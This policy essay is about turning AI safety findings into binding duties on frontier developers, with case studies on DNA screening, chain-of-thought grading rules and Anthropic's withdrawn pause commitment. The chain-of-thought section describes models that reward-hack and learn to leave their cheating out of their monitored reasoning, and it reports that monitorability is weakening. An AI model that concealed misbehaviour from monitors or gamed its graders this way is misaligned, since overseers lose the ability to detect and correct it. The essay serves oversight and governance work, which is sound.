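# Making AI Safety Research Binding on Frontier Developers

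## Why a safety finding does not bind anyone

AI safety research is the study of how AI systems could cause serious harm and how people might prevent it. Much of it concerns frontier developers, companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Researchers test these companies' models for dangerous abilities, look for signs of deception and design safeguards. They worry mainly about catastrophic risk, which means mass death or very large damage, for example from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an AI system that escapes human control.

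A research paper has no legal force. A developer can ignore it, or can adopt the safeguard it recommends and drop it once it costs money or slows a release. A duty is binding if someone other than the developer can check and enforce it, and the developer cannot cancel it alone. Few safety measures meet these conditions. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, found that most risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to write some of it into law.

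Some of this gap is desirable, because findings can be wrong. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may entrench a measure that does not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed. But developers also fail to take many measures whose value is hardly in doubt, and the dilemma does not apply to those.

### Three routes from finding to practice

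The simplest route is persuasion. Researchers publish their findings, talk to company staff and hope the developer adopts the measure. Ryan Greenblatt of the non-profit Redwood Research has outlined Plans A to D, ranked by how hard the world might try to make AI safe. In Plan D, he pictures roughly ten people inside each company trying to put safeguards in place. Persuasion works best when the safety tax is small, meaning the developer gives up little money, speed or model performance by adopting the measure. It works less well when the tax is large, because the people who would bear it also decide whether to adopt the measure.

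Another route is to give careful developers more talent, more money or a lead over their competitors. A company that is many months ahead can spend some of that time on safety. This only works if the company is still careful once it is ahead, and it does nothing about the other developers.

The remaining route is to bind every developer at once, so that careful companies are not at a disadvantage to careless ones. This is slow and needs political support, and mistakes written into law are hard to remove. One route can lead to another. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the British-based research centre GovAI, notes that companies' voluntary policies became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

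### The plan of 2024

Many researchers put their effort into persuading and empowering. *Have we already lost?*, an April 2026 retrospective by a member of the AI safety community, describes "the plan" as its author understood it in mid-2024. Researchers would buy time and use it to get work out of AI systems strong enough to double or triple research productivity, with control methods that only had to work on systems of about that strength. They would then turn this work into technical and policy solutions for far more capable systems. The author thinks that last step got the least effort, and that many people hoped to improvise it.

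The preferred way to gain time was the if-then commitment, a promise to add a safeguard, or stop, once a model shows a named dangerous capability. Developers put these promises in safety frameworks, their published policies on testing for severe risks and responding to them. Someone has to find out whether a model has the capability, so the planners directed a lot of talent into evaluations, the tests that show this. They also hoped that evaluations would build political will. And they invested heavily in Anthropic, as a place to do technical research, a pioneer of voluntary commitments and a way to have a say in decisions.

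The planners assumed that nobody could halt AI development in the near term, but that there might be enough political will for conditional promises that would allow a pause when AI became truly dangerous.

*Have we already lost?* reports that the community carried out the plan, but that many of its governance hopes failed anyway and the community lost its independence by going "all-in" on Anthropic. It still answers its title question with no. A commenter objected that the plan belonged only to the circle around Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, and that Lightcone, the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, had worked to keep other plans alive. That correction seems fair, but the plan still had a weakness, since only the company that had made a promise could enforce it once it became burdensome. Anthropic had originally promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards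 in place, but it rewrote its policy in February 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that by that summer OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some of the four companies now made a pause depend on what competitors did.

### Known measures that go unused

The most detailed measure of how much developers leave undone comes from SaferAI, a French non-profit that released ratings of the companies' safety frameworks in July 2025, as Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) give the full method in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power and scored twelve companies' frameworks on each, from 0% (no mention) to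 100% (the highest possible standard). Firm promises scored higher than phrases like "we may consider". The criteria fall under four equally weighted headings. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, with 26% for identifying risks, 21% for analysing them, 41% for treating them and 49% for governance. The median overall score was 18%.

A low score measured against the nuclear industry does not prove much about an industry as young as AI. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a more telling figure, which they call the peer ceiling. They took the best score that any of the twelve companies had reached on each of the 65 criteria, then combined those scores using the usual weights. The result is 54%. A company that only copied the best provision among its peers for each criterion would therefore score three times the median and 20 percentage points more than the leader.

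The gap between the ceiling and the median is widest in governance, where the ceiling is 75% and the median is 20%. No company needs a research breakthrough to appoint an executive risk officer, yet the median score for having one is 0%, and seven of the twelve companies score zero on internal audit. More research would help in risk analysis, where the ceiling is only 39% and companies have no good method to copy.

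The scores have limits. They measure what companies have written down, and a company may do more or less than it writes. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual summary of a model's test results, although its framework committed it to sharing such results. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, the Emirati company that came third. Anthropic's score is for a May 2025 version of its policy.

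The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, has newer grades based on a wider range of evidence. It asked seven experts to judge nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic earned the highest overall grade, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed, with Mistral last. No company got above a C- on existential safety, which concerns keeping control of highly advanced systems.

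Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, once thought that solving misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend, would take a brilliant new insight. Five years later, Shlegeris thinks researchers know of about 40 measures that together would probably remove much of the problem. None of them seems very hard, but Shlegeris has become far more pessimistic about how many of them companies have the time or appetite for. This is one researcher's impression, and a developer could reply that 40 easy measures would be hard to carry out together.

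An older example comes from biology. Companies that make DNA to order can screen each order for sequences from dangerous pathogens and check who the customer is. This matters for AI because a model that helps someone design a pathogen is less dangerous if no supplier will make the DNA. Chemists built a poliovirus from scratch in 2002. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* recounts that a US government advisory board urged attention to the point of sale in 2006, and some suppliers began to screen soon after. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) trace the later policy in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*. The government issued voluntary guidance in 2010 and revised it in 2023. An executive order then made screening a condition of federal funding, but another order revoked that condition in mid-2025.

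For two decades, screening had wide support, but the law did not require it. That changed in part in the autumn of 2026, when California enacted a mandatory screening law on 30 September, according to CalMatters' *AB 1864* (2026), and the White House issued a national policy on 5 November for anyone who takes federal life-science money. The national policy does not cover private buyers. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that also works on biological threats, criticises this gap because a supplier with only private customers has little reason to bear the cost of screening. Three suppliers, Twist Bioscience, Integrated DNA Technologies and Ginkgo Bioworks, have endorsed a bill to make screening mandatory nationwide, according to Senator Cotton's office. A company that already screens has reason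 to support the bill, since it would put the same cost on its competitors.

### What makes a duty binding

Governments have five main instruments for making safety findings binding. Regulation sets rules for an industry, which the government enforces, usually through an agency that can inspect and fine companies. Licensing is stricter because it requires a company to get official approval before developing or releasing a model. Liability makes a company pay, through the courts, for harm it has caused; under strict liability, it pays even if it was careful. Compute governance controls the chips and data centres that training requires, for instance through a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. A treaty is an agreement between states, each of which must then impose it on its own companies.

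The name of an instrument is only a partial guide to how binding it is, because a regulation can be weak and a contract can be strict. How binding a duty is depends on the answers to five questions, given below for a developer's own safety framework and for the two new DNA rules.

| | A developer's safety framework | California's AB 1864 | The federal DNA policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes it? | The developer | The state legislature, borrowing a federal text of 2024 | The White House; the standards agency NIST adds the technical rules |
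| Whom does it cover? | That developer | Everyone who makes or sells synthetic DNA or DNA-printing machines in the state | Recipients of federal life-science money and, through them, their suppliers |
| Who checks? | The developer, or an auditor it hires | Suppliers vouch for themselves in public; the Attorney General can sue | NIST, which tests suppliers and their screening tools |
| What follows a breach? | Criticism, unless a law adds a penalty | Up to $5,000 a day | Loss of funding, for up to five years |
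| Who can cancel it? | The developer | The legislature, or Congress by overriding state law | This president or a later one |

A company that writes its own duty can word it so that it cannot be broken. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve frameworks use wording like "as appropriate" even for major decisions such as a pause. California's legislators had a similar problem when they borrowed federal text that contains many recommendations. Their statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1864* (2026), makes every "should" in that text a requirement for suppliers.

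A single gap in coverage can be enough to defeat a safeguard. If four DNA suppliers turn a buyer away, the buyer needs only a fifth that does not screen. The gaps among AI companies are large. When Stelling and colleagues made their assessment, six companies, including Mistral, had not published the safety frameworks they promised at the 2024 Seoul summit, and Alibaba and DeepSeek had never signed the pledge.

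Outsiders cannot judge a company's safety practices from its published documents, because the quality of the documents may not match the quality of the practices. Someone has to check the practices directly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that independent auditors test developers' systems and verify their safety claims, with deep and secure access to non-public information.

One person or company can sometimes cancel a safety commitment. In 2025, the president ended the federal screening condition with a signature. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks, and the final framework, which xAI published in August 2025, left the thresholds out. California's AB 1864 guards against such changes by recognizing only the September 2024 version of the federal text, so later federal revisions can't weaken the state's requirement.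 They can't improve it either unless the legislature acts, and the White House replaced its 2024 text five weeks after California had written that version into law.

### When a penalty deters

A penalty deters a company that is weighing costs and benefits if

*p* × *F* > *G*

where *p* is the probability that someone catches and proves the breach, *F* is the penalty and *G* is what the company gains by the breach. Take a DNA supplier in California that skips screening for a full year. At $5,000 a day it risks at most $1,825,000. If the chance of getting caught is one in five (an invented figure), the expected penalty is $365,000, and a supplier that saves more than this comes out ahead. The federal policy threatens much more. A university can lose its funding, and NTI points out that one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

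Fines may not deter frontier AI developers. Suppose a developer would gain $500 million by breaking a rule and releasing a model a month early. If the chance of detection is one in five, the fine would have to exceed $2.5 billion to make the violation unprofitable. Detection may well be less likely than that because the company holds much of the evidence, which is a large part of the case for audits. The expected gain can also exceed any fine. A company that believes the winner of the race will dominate the world economy will not stop for a few billion dollars, so a government that wants to stop it has to withhold permission or chips. A company can also lobby for repeal if that costs less than obeying or breaking the rule.

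The condition fails most completely for the harms that worry safety researchers most. No court can collect more than a company is worth. If a developer worth $500 billion causes $5 trillion of damage, it can pay at most a tenth of the damages, so it will take more risk than it would if it had to pay in full. If the damage is human extinction, or a collapse that takes the courts with it, nobody is left to collect the penalty, so *F* is zero regardless of the amount set by statute. A penalty can only deter that kind of harm if it applies to an earlier failure, such as a skipped test or a missing safeguard, and someone has to check for that failure before the model is in use.

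## One finding followed towards a rule: do not penalise a model's written reasoning

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, or CoT. Developers read it, or have a second model read it, for signs of cheating on the task or ignoring instructions.

In reinforcement learning (RL), a program or another model, called the grader, scores each of a model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Safety researchers advise developers not to show the grader the model's written reasoning. If a developer tries to stop cheating by having the grader penalise reasoning that reveals it, the model can raise its score either by not cheating or by cheating and leaving the plan out of its reasoning. The advice takes little effort to follow, and the leading developers broadly agree with it, so it ought to be among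 the easier findings to turn into a duty.

### From an experiment to a request

In the main experiment, from 2025, OpenAI researchers were training an advanced reasoning model on coding tasks, and the model kept finding ways to score well without doing the work, which is known as reward hacking. People could not realistically check the code by hand, since a model might write more than 10,000 complex lines, so the researchers had an older model, GPT-4o, read the reasoning. It caught reward hacking much better than a monitor that saw only the model's actions and outputs. The researchers then made the monitor's verdict part of the reward. A little of this pressure helped, but under more pressure the model kept cheating and its reasoning no longer revealed it.

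In July 2025, researchers from several leading developers and outside bodies published a joint position paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025). They described readable reasoning as a new and fragile opportunity for safety, while conceding that monitoring it would miss some misbehaviour. They recommended that frontier developers "consider the impact of development decisions" on monitorability. The request is sensible coming from scientists, but a company could consider the impact and go ahead anyway, and nobody could show that it had failed to comply.

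### Slips at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Open talk of shortcuts fell by 61%, and the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as a reason for its policy of not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning.

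*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. Solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common during training. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start of the run and did not mention 11 of them in its reasoning. If shortcuts grew in line with those features, it took 126 at the end and did not mention 46. Admitted shortcuts would have fallen from 89 to 80, so anyone counting only those would have thought the model was improving. In a comparable Google run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This makes it much more likely that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning some of its shortcuts.

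Anthropic's errors reached models that people were using. In an April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given reward code access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of training episodes. The error was confined to computer use, office tasks and a small set of science and engineering problems. It also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic does not know whether the error significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons.

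Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists two earlier cases. A separate error in Opus 4.6 affected fewer than 0.01% of samples but came near the end of training. With Claude Opus 4, Anthropic seems not to have decided whether it wanted to avoid the practice. Redwood guesses that many teams were building training tasks in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them. It estimates that noticing the later error would have taken a few person-hours, and setting up a process to catch most such errors in advance a couple of person-weeks. In Anthropic's defence, Redwood points out that the company's safety claims did not rely much on written reasoning, so protecting it was not a top priority.

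The same article praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of grading. Weeks later, OpenAI reported that it had made the mistake too. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, OpenAI built a system to detect such errors automatically, ran it over past training and found that graders had seen the reasoning of several recent models. For one of them, GPT-5.4 Thinking, the grader that saw its reasoning had scored 1.5% of the attempts in training.

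So well-informed outsiders had believed that OpenAI was complying, and OpenAI itself had not known otherwise. None of these companies rejected the principle.

### Drafting the duty

The research finding is about an effect: grading the reasoning can hide misconduct. A rule against hiding misconduct would be nearly impossible to enforce, because a regulator would have to prove what a model would otherwise have written. But whether the grader received the reasoning is a question of fact, and the developer's own software can answer it. A legislature could write:

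> A frontier developer must not give a model's written reasoning to any person or program that scores the model's attempts in training or selects examples for it to learn from. The developer must test for breaches before and during training, keep the results for five years, and report every breach to the regulator within 15 days of finding it.

The text covers rewards as well as penalties, because rewarding innocent-looking reasoning has much the same effect as penalising an admission. It also covers the selection of training examples. Anthropic says that it screened some of the transcripts used to train Mythos Preview with filters that had access to the reasoning, and it would have to stop doing this or ask for an exemption.

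The duty should apply to every training run that contributes to a model the developer releases or uses internally. This must include runs that contribute only through training data, because developers train new models partly on the output of old ones. Anthropic acknowledges that the chain of model transcripts it has trained on goes back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Runs that contribute to no released or internally used model should be exempt. Otherwise the law would forbid the experiments that established the finding, and Google's small run would count as a breach even though it led to no product.

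To prove compliance, a developer would keep a record of exactly what each grader received, and someone would read a random sample. Redwood suggests 100 samples. If a share *q* of the inputs contains reasoning that should not be there, the chance that *n* random samples include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

An inspector who reads 100 samples has a chance above 99.9% of finding an error the size of Anthropic's 8%, and about a 78% chance of finding one the size of OpenAI's 1.5%. For an error affecting 0.01% of inputs, the chance is only 1%, and the inspector would need about 30,000 samples to raise it to 95%. Reading samples is therefore not enough. Redwood also describes an automatic test, in which the developer takes a finished attempt, changes only the reasoning and has the grader score it again. If the score moves by more than its normal random variation, the reasoning is affecting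 the score. That variation would hide a very faint influence, so the developer needs both checks.

Somebody other than the developer has to see these records, and existing outside reviews do not examine them in such detail. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, relied only on Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could veto publication but redacted nothing, and the reviewers expect different terms in future. To enforce this rule, an inspector would need the grading code, the stored inputs and the right to choose which runs to examine. A government testing body, or an auditor accountable to one, could do the work.

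An exposure should count as an accident if the developer ran the required tests, reported the exposure in time and fixed the cause. A second exposure through a fault the developer already knew about should not count. This definition is deliberately lenient, because a heavy fine for every exposure would discourage companies from looking for them. The public knows about the errors at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI because the companies disclosed them, and OpenAI found its own by going back through old training runs.

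The sanction should therefore fall mainly on missing tests and concealment. Skipping the tests saves very little. If two person-weeks cost $40,000 and the chance of detection is one in five (both invented figures), any fine above $200,000 means that skipping them costs more than it saves on average. The fine for hiding an exposure has to be far larger, because an honest report might delay a release. Even when the exposure was an accident, the developer should also be barred from citing that model's reasoning as evidence of safety until an inspector is satisfied that it is still informative. This would matter to OpenAI, which calls the ability to monitor its models a core pillar of its safety cases (its arguments that a model is safe enough).

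### Would the rule go out of date?

It might, and fairly soon. In March 2026 OpenAI published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, which presented this weakness as reassuring because a model that cannot control its reasoning has trouble keeping things out of it. By November the company was much less reassuring. Its *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better basic training and some architecture changes let a model do more without written reasoning, and that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase its control over what it writes. The researchers call these measures imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more intelligent.

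Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, sees the same trend. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. One of the institute's tests measures the hardest mathematics problem a model can solve without written working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes (凤凰网科技, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026), while no earlier model tested had got past about six minutes.

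An obsolete rule of this kind would do little direct harm, because complying is so easy, but people might go on trusting it. A developer could switch to an architecture that produces no readable reasoning and still comply fully. O'Keefe and Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, take a broader position that would cover this case: advances in capability cannot come at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise the system. The narrow rule is enforceable today, but a law based on this broader position probably isn't. It would need an agreed measure of how much scrutiny is enough, and AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

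### Can anyone outside check it?

Redwood's review of the OpenAI case shows how much an outsider can learn without inspection powers. OpenAI argued that the exposure had done little damage, because seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores and OpenAI's measure of monitorability stayed fairly constant. Redwood found that this removed about 80% of the concern the exposure had added. It still saw perhaps a 3% chance that training had taught the models to stop mentioning something alarming, such as an aim of gaining power. It could not narrow this estimate much further, partly because the scale of OpenAI's training is a trade secret. Redwood wrote that a reader who assumed OpenAI was selecting its evidence to look good would not find OpenAI's argument convincing at all.

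An inspector's job would be easier under the draft rule, because the inspector would only need to establish what the graders received, not what they did with it. The inspector could also see trade secrets in confidence. However, the developer keeps the logs and could leave a run out of them. Repeating the tests on runs that the inspector chose would make omitting a run riskier, but still possible.

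### Writing unfinished science into law

The most worrying objection for a legislator is that the rule may target a minor cause of uninformative reasoning. Redwood notes that training on a model's outputs alone can also change its reasoning, and that a new model can inherit uninformative reasoning from older models whose output it is trained on. It thinks either could easily matter more than the small amount of accidental grading of reasoning at OpenAI, and it warns activists and company staff against focusing too much on the ban. Greenblatt suspects that the reasoning of Anthropic's models is less informative than that of OpenAI's, and that such accidents are not the main reason.

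Small exposures may also be harmless, so a total ban might forbid something safe or even useful. OpenAI deliberately graded reasoning in several experiments, and the properties it examined did not change substantially. All but one of these experiments had more affected samples than any of its released models. Redwood finds this persuasive for those properties, but points out that others, such as how often a model mentions a bad aim, could respond quite differently.

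These doubts apply much more to the ban than to the duties to test, record and report. Whatever researchers conclude about grading, they will want to know which models it affected. A legislature could make the record-keeping permanent and let the ban lapse after, say, three years unless legislators vote to renew it. In the meantime, an agency could set the sample sizes and grant exemptions, which would avoid the problem California created when it tied its DNA law to one version of a federal text. But an agency that can update a rule can also loosen it under pressure from the companies.

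No law or code in force appears to explicitly forbid penalising a model's written reasoning. But California's SB 53 and the European Code of Practice hold developers to safety procedures they write themselves, so a company that added the ban to its safety framework could become accountable for following it, though it could also remove the ban later.

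## Anthropic's promise to pause and its withdrawal

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is the best-known case of a company removing a promise from its own safety framework. When Anthropic published the policy in September 2023, no other frontier developer had one. The policy's terms allowed Anthropic to withdraw its promise to pause, which it did in February 2026. According to *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long Term Benefit Trust*, the company's 2023 announcement, the board could change the policy after consulting the trust, a group of outside trustees who help choose the board.

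### Capability, test, safeguard, pause

The RSP consisted of if-then commitments, and the one about weapons had the most practical effect. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR's comparison of company frameworks, reproduces the wording then in force. The commitment applied if a model could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

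To test for this in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, Anthropic measured how much the model helped novices, how well it could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and how it scored on a public set of biology questions. From October 2024, staff had to make a positive case that a model was still well short of the threshold, and a good result on a fixed test was no longer enough.

If they couldn't, Anthropic had to put in place the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards. Some of these protected the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. The rest made misuse harder, mainly through classifiers, which are models that check users' requests and the main model's answers and block dangerous ones. If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic had to wait. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original text's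 statement that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

This commitment worked at least once. Anthropic was not certain whether its models had crossed the threshold, but it switched on the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution. Anthropic (2026) says the policy led it to develop better classifiers and that it handled the burden without much difficulty.

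Anthropic also adjusted the rules as it went. Its public history of the policy lists the ways the company fell short in the first year (Anthropic, 2026). One round of tests was three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Anthropic responded in part by extending the interval between tests from three months to six. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of thieves that ASL-3 security had to stop, arguing that few employees could steal a model and that the change barely affected the risk. These changes were small and the reasons plausible, but Anthropic was writing the rules it had to follow.

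### A template for rivals and for law

Anthropic never expected its own restraint to be enough. It hoped that rivals would copy its policy in a "race to the top", and that these policies would then become industry standards or inform laws. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the RSP, explains that legislators could treat what companies already did as a "floor" for regulation if political will turned out strong, and that voluntary policies might be the best anyone could get if it turned out weak.

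Other developers copied Anthropic's policy, though often in a weaker form. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within a few months. Sixteen companies promised at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to publish one, four more joined later, and by METR's count twelve had published one by December 2025. All twelve described safeguards for released models, but Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI set no conditions for halting development. *Have we already lost?*, whose author co-wrote the original proposal for such policies, ranks the OpenAI and DeepMind frameworks next after Anthropic's but finds them substantially less strict.

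Legislators copied the approach too, and California's SB 53 makes a company's framework enforceable. But Anthropic had also hoped that governments would impose stronger rules when models reached dangerous capabilities, and they mostly did not. Anthropic found that its thresholds were too ambiguous to convince anyone. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could not argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to settle the matter, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

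### What the 2026 rewrite removed

By early 2026 Anthropic was having the same trouble with its threshold for AI research. On 10 February it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold, but added that ruling this out was becoming harder and relied on more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which differs from the earlier versions mainly as follows.

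| | Before 24 February 2026 | From version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Anthropic brings the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level, whatever rivals do | Anthropic recommends such a standard to the whole industry but does not promise to meet it alone |
| If a safeguard is missing | Anthropic pauses | Anthropic must delay only in two situations, both of which depend on competitors |
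| Future safeguards | Requirements attached to numbered safety levels | Public goals in a "Frontier Safety Roadmap", which Anthropic can change |
| Reporting | Reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards | A "Risk Report" on all public models and some internal ones every three to six months |

Anthropic retained some firm promises, including one to maintain protections at least as strong as ASL-3 against its models helping with known chemical and biological weapons. The gap between what it recommends and what it promises is widest for AI systems that can do the work of a top research team. For these systems, it recommends that a developer show that nobody, including a team backed by a leading state, becomes significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research, central logs of its AI development, alignment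 checks, better internal attacks on its safeguards, and progress reports on these efforts.

Anthropic's two remaining duties to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could double the pace of AI progress. The first applies when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second applies when it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is about to, can make a strong safety case, and Anthropic's own safeguards are worse. If one careless company is a month behind, neither duty applies, because Anthropic has no clear lead and not all of its competitors are careful. The policy therefore leaves a pause to Anthropic's discretion in a close race with a careless rival, the case that most worries safety researchers.

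The chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether the risk is acceptable. If they rely heavily on the argument that rivals are dangerous anyway, the board and the trust must also approve. If the public version of a report on a highly capable model leaves out important information, an outside reviewer must see a nearly complete version. The reviewer may criticise it in public but can't block a release.

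Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. The April versions let the trust demand outside reviews and approve the reviewers, which gave people outside the management a little more power. They also made explicit that Anthropic remained free to pause at other times. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) uses the wording "would strongly consider pausing", which obliges it to do very little. The July version redefined the threshold for automated research. AI tools that dramatically speed up progress do not by themselves cross it if other sources of progress are slowing and the overall pace holds steady. Anthropic wants the threshold to catch runaway acceleration, and it admits that this has been hard to define. Both duties to delay depend on the definition. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version as the latest.

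### Was a lone pause pointless?

Anthropic's main reason for the change was that its rivals weren't bound. It wrote that if one developer pauses while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful developer loses its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense while competitors were "blazing ahead".

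The argument rests on a stronger premise than it seems to, which is that a pause would increase the risk from rivals by more than it reduced the risk from Anthropic. Suppose that Anthropic's next model would add 1 percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe, and its rivals' models 8 points (both figures are invented). A pause would remove Anthropic's 1 point, so it would make the world less safe only if it raised the rivals' share by more than that, perhaps because customers and researchers moved to less careful companies. That could be true, but Anthropic offered no estimate of the effect and had a large financial stake in the answer. It also conceded that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it withdrew the promise before rivals had forced the choice.

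Anthropic's other reasons are harder to dismiss. A single company may be unable to put in place some of the safeguards for future models. RAND, a research institute, concluded that a level of security meant to stop the most capable states is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic says it could have made compliance easy by defining its higher safety levels loosely, but chose to admit the problem instead.

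Karnofsky also gives a reason that has little to do with rivals. Under the old policy, a finding that a model was dangerous could cost the company a fortune, which Karnofsky says created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky does not think Anthropic gave in to that pressure. Still, this seems the best argument for the rewrite, and an equally good one for having someone else run the tests, because a company that must penalize itself for an alarming test result has a reason not to find one.

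Critics answer that the promise was supposed to hold even when it became hard to keep. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the watchdog group the Midas Project, Gallagher cites a July 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that companies would easily discard such policies "once they become inconvenient". They argued that investors who pay for billion-dollar training runs won't tolerate commitments that reduce returns. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* cited an earlier definition of if-then commitments, which included delaying development "if needed", and found it odd to read this as "unless other groups are not also delaying". However, the same early text discussed escape clauses. Long before the rewrite, a reviewer of *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long Term Benefit Trust* argued that the policy had never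 strictly required a pause, and that Anthropic had misled the safety community by presenting it as if it did.

Anthropic's withdrawal could presumably also reverse the race to the top by leading other companies to weaken their safety commitments. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, reports that many observers now ask why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic could not keep.

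The softer policy has produced some results. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method that could break its biological and chemical safeguards as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to try. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it finished in October, almost three months early. Anthropic's reporting is also fairly frank. A heading in its August *Risk Report* (2026) rates catastrophic harm from unknown, pervasive misalignment as only "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Public goals can therefore get work done, but they are much less likely to stop a company from doing something it badly wants to do.

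### The delay of November 2026

Although Anthropic had no duty to slow down, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November 2026 that it would delay its next model by at least six weeks to improve alignment and better protect the model's weights. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had pushed back training, while *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes a delay to the release. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company might extend it in January. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 people from building models to safety and security work, in addition to dozens it had already moved.

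The delay counts against the most cynical reading of the rewrite, but it is weak evidence that Anthropic would make a costly pause, because it is short and Anthropic alone decides when it ends. The company had gone public that month, and its shares rose by about 7% after the announcement. The delay also came within weeks of a public statement, organised by the Center for AI Safety, that Anthropic was not a safe AI company.

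In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay announcing the delay, Amodei (2026) still calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first. Amodei wants legislation to slow development instead. One proposal is a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day version on itself. As in version 3.0, the rule for a company acting alone is milder than the rule proposed for everyone.

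### OpenAI's exception and xAI's number

OpenAI had made its framework depend on rivals' behavior in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic did. Under that version, OpenAI may not release a model with a "High" capability in areas such as biology or cybersecurity until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. But if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It promised to first confirm that the risk landscape had changed, to announce the adjustment, to check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

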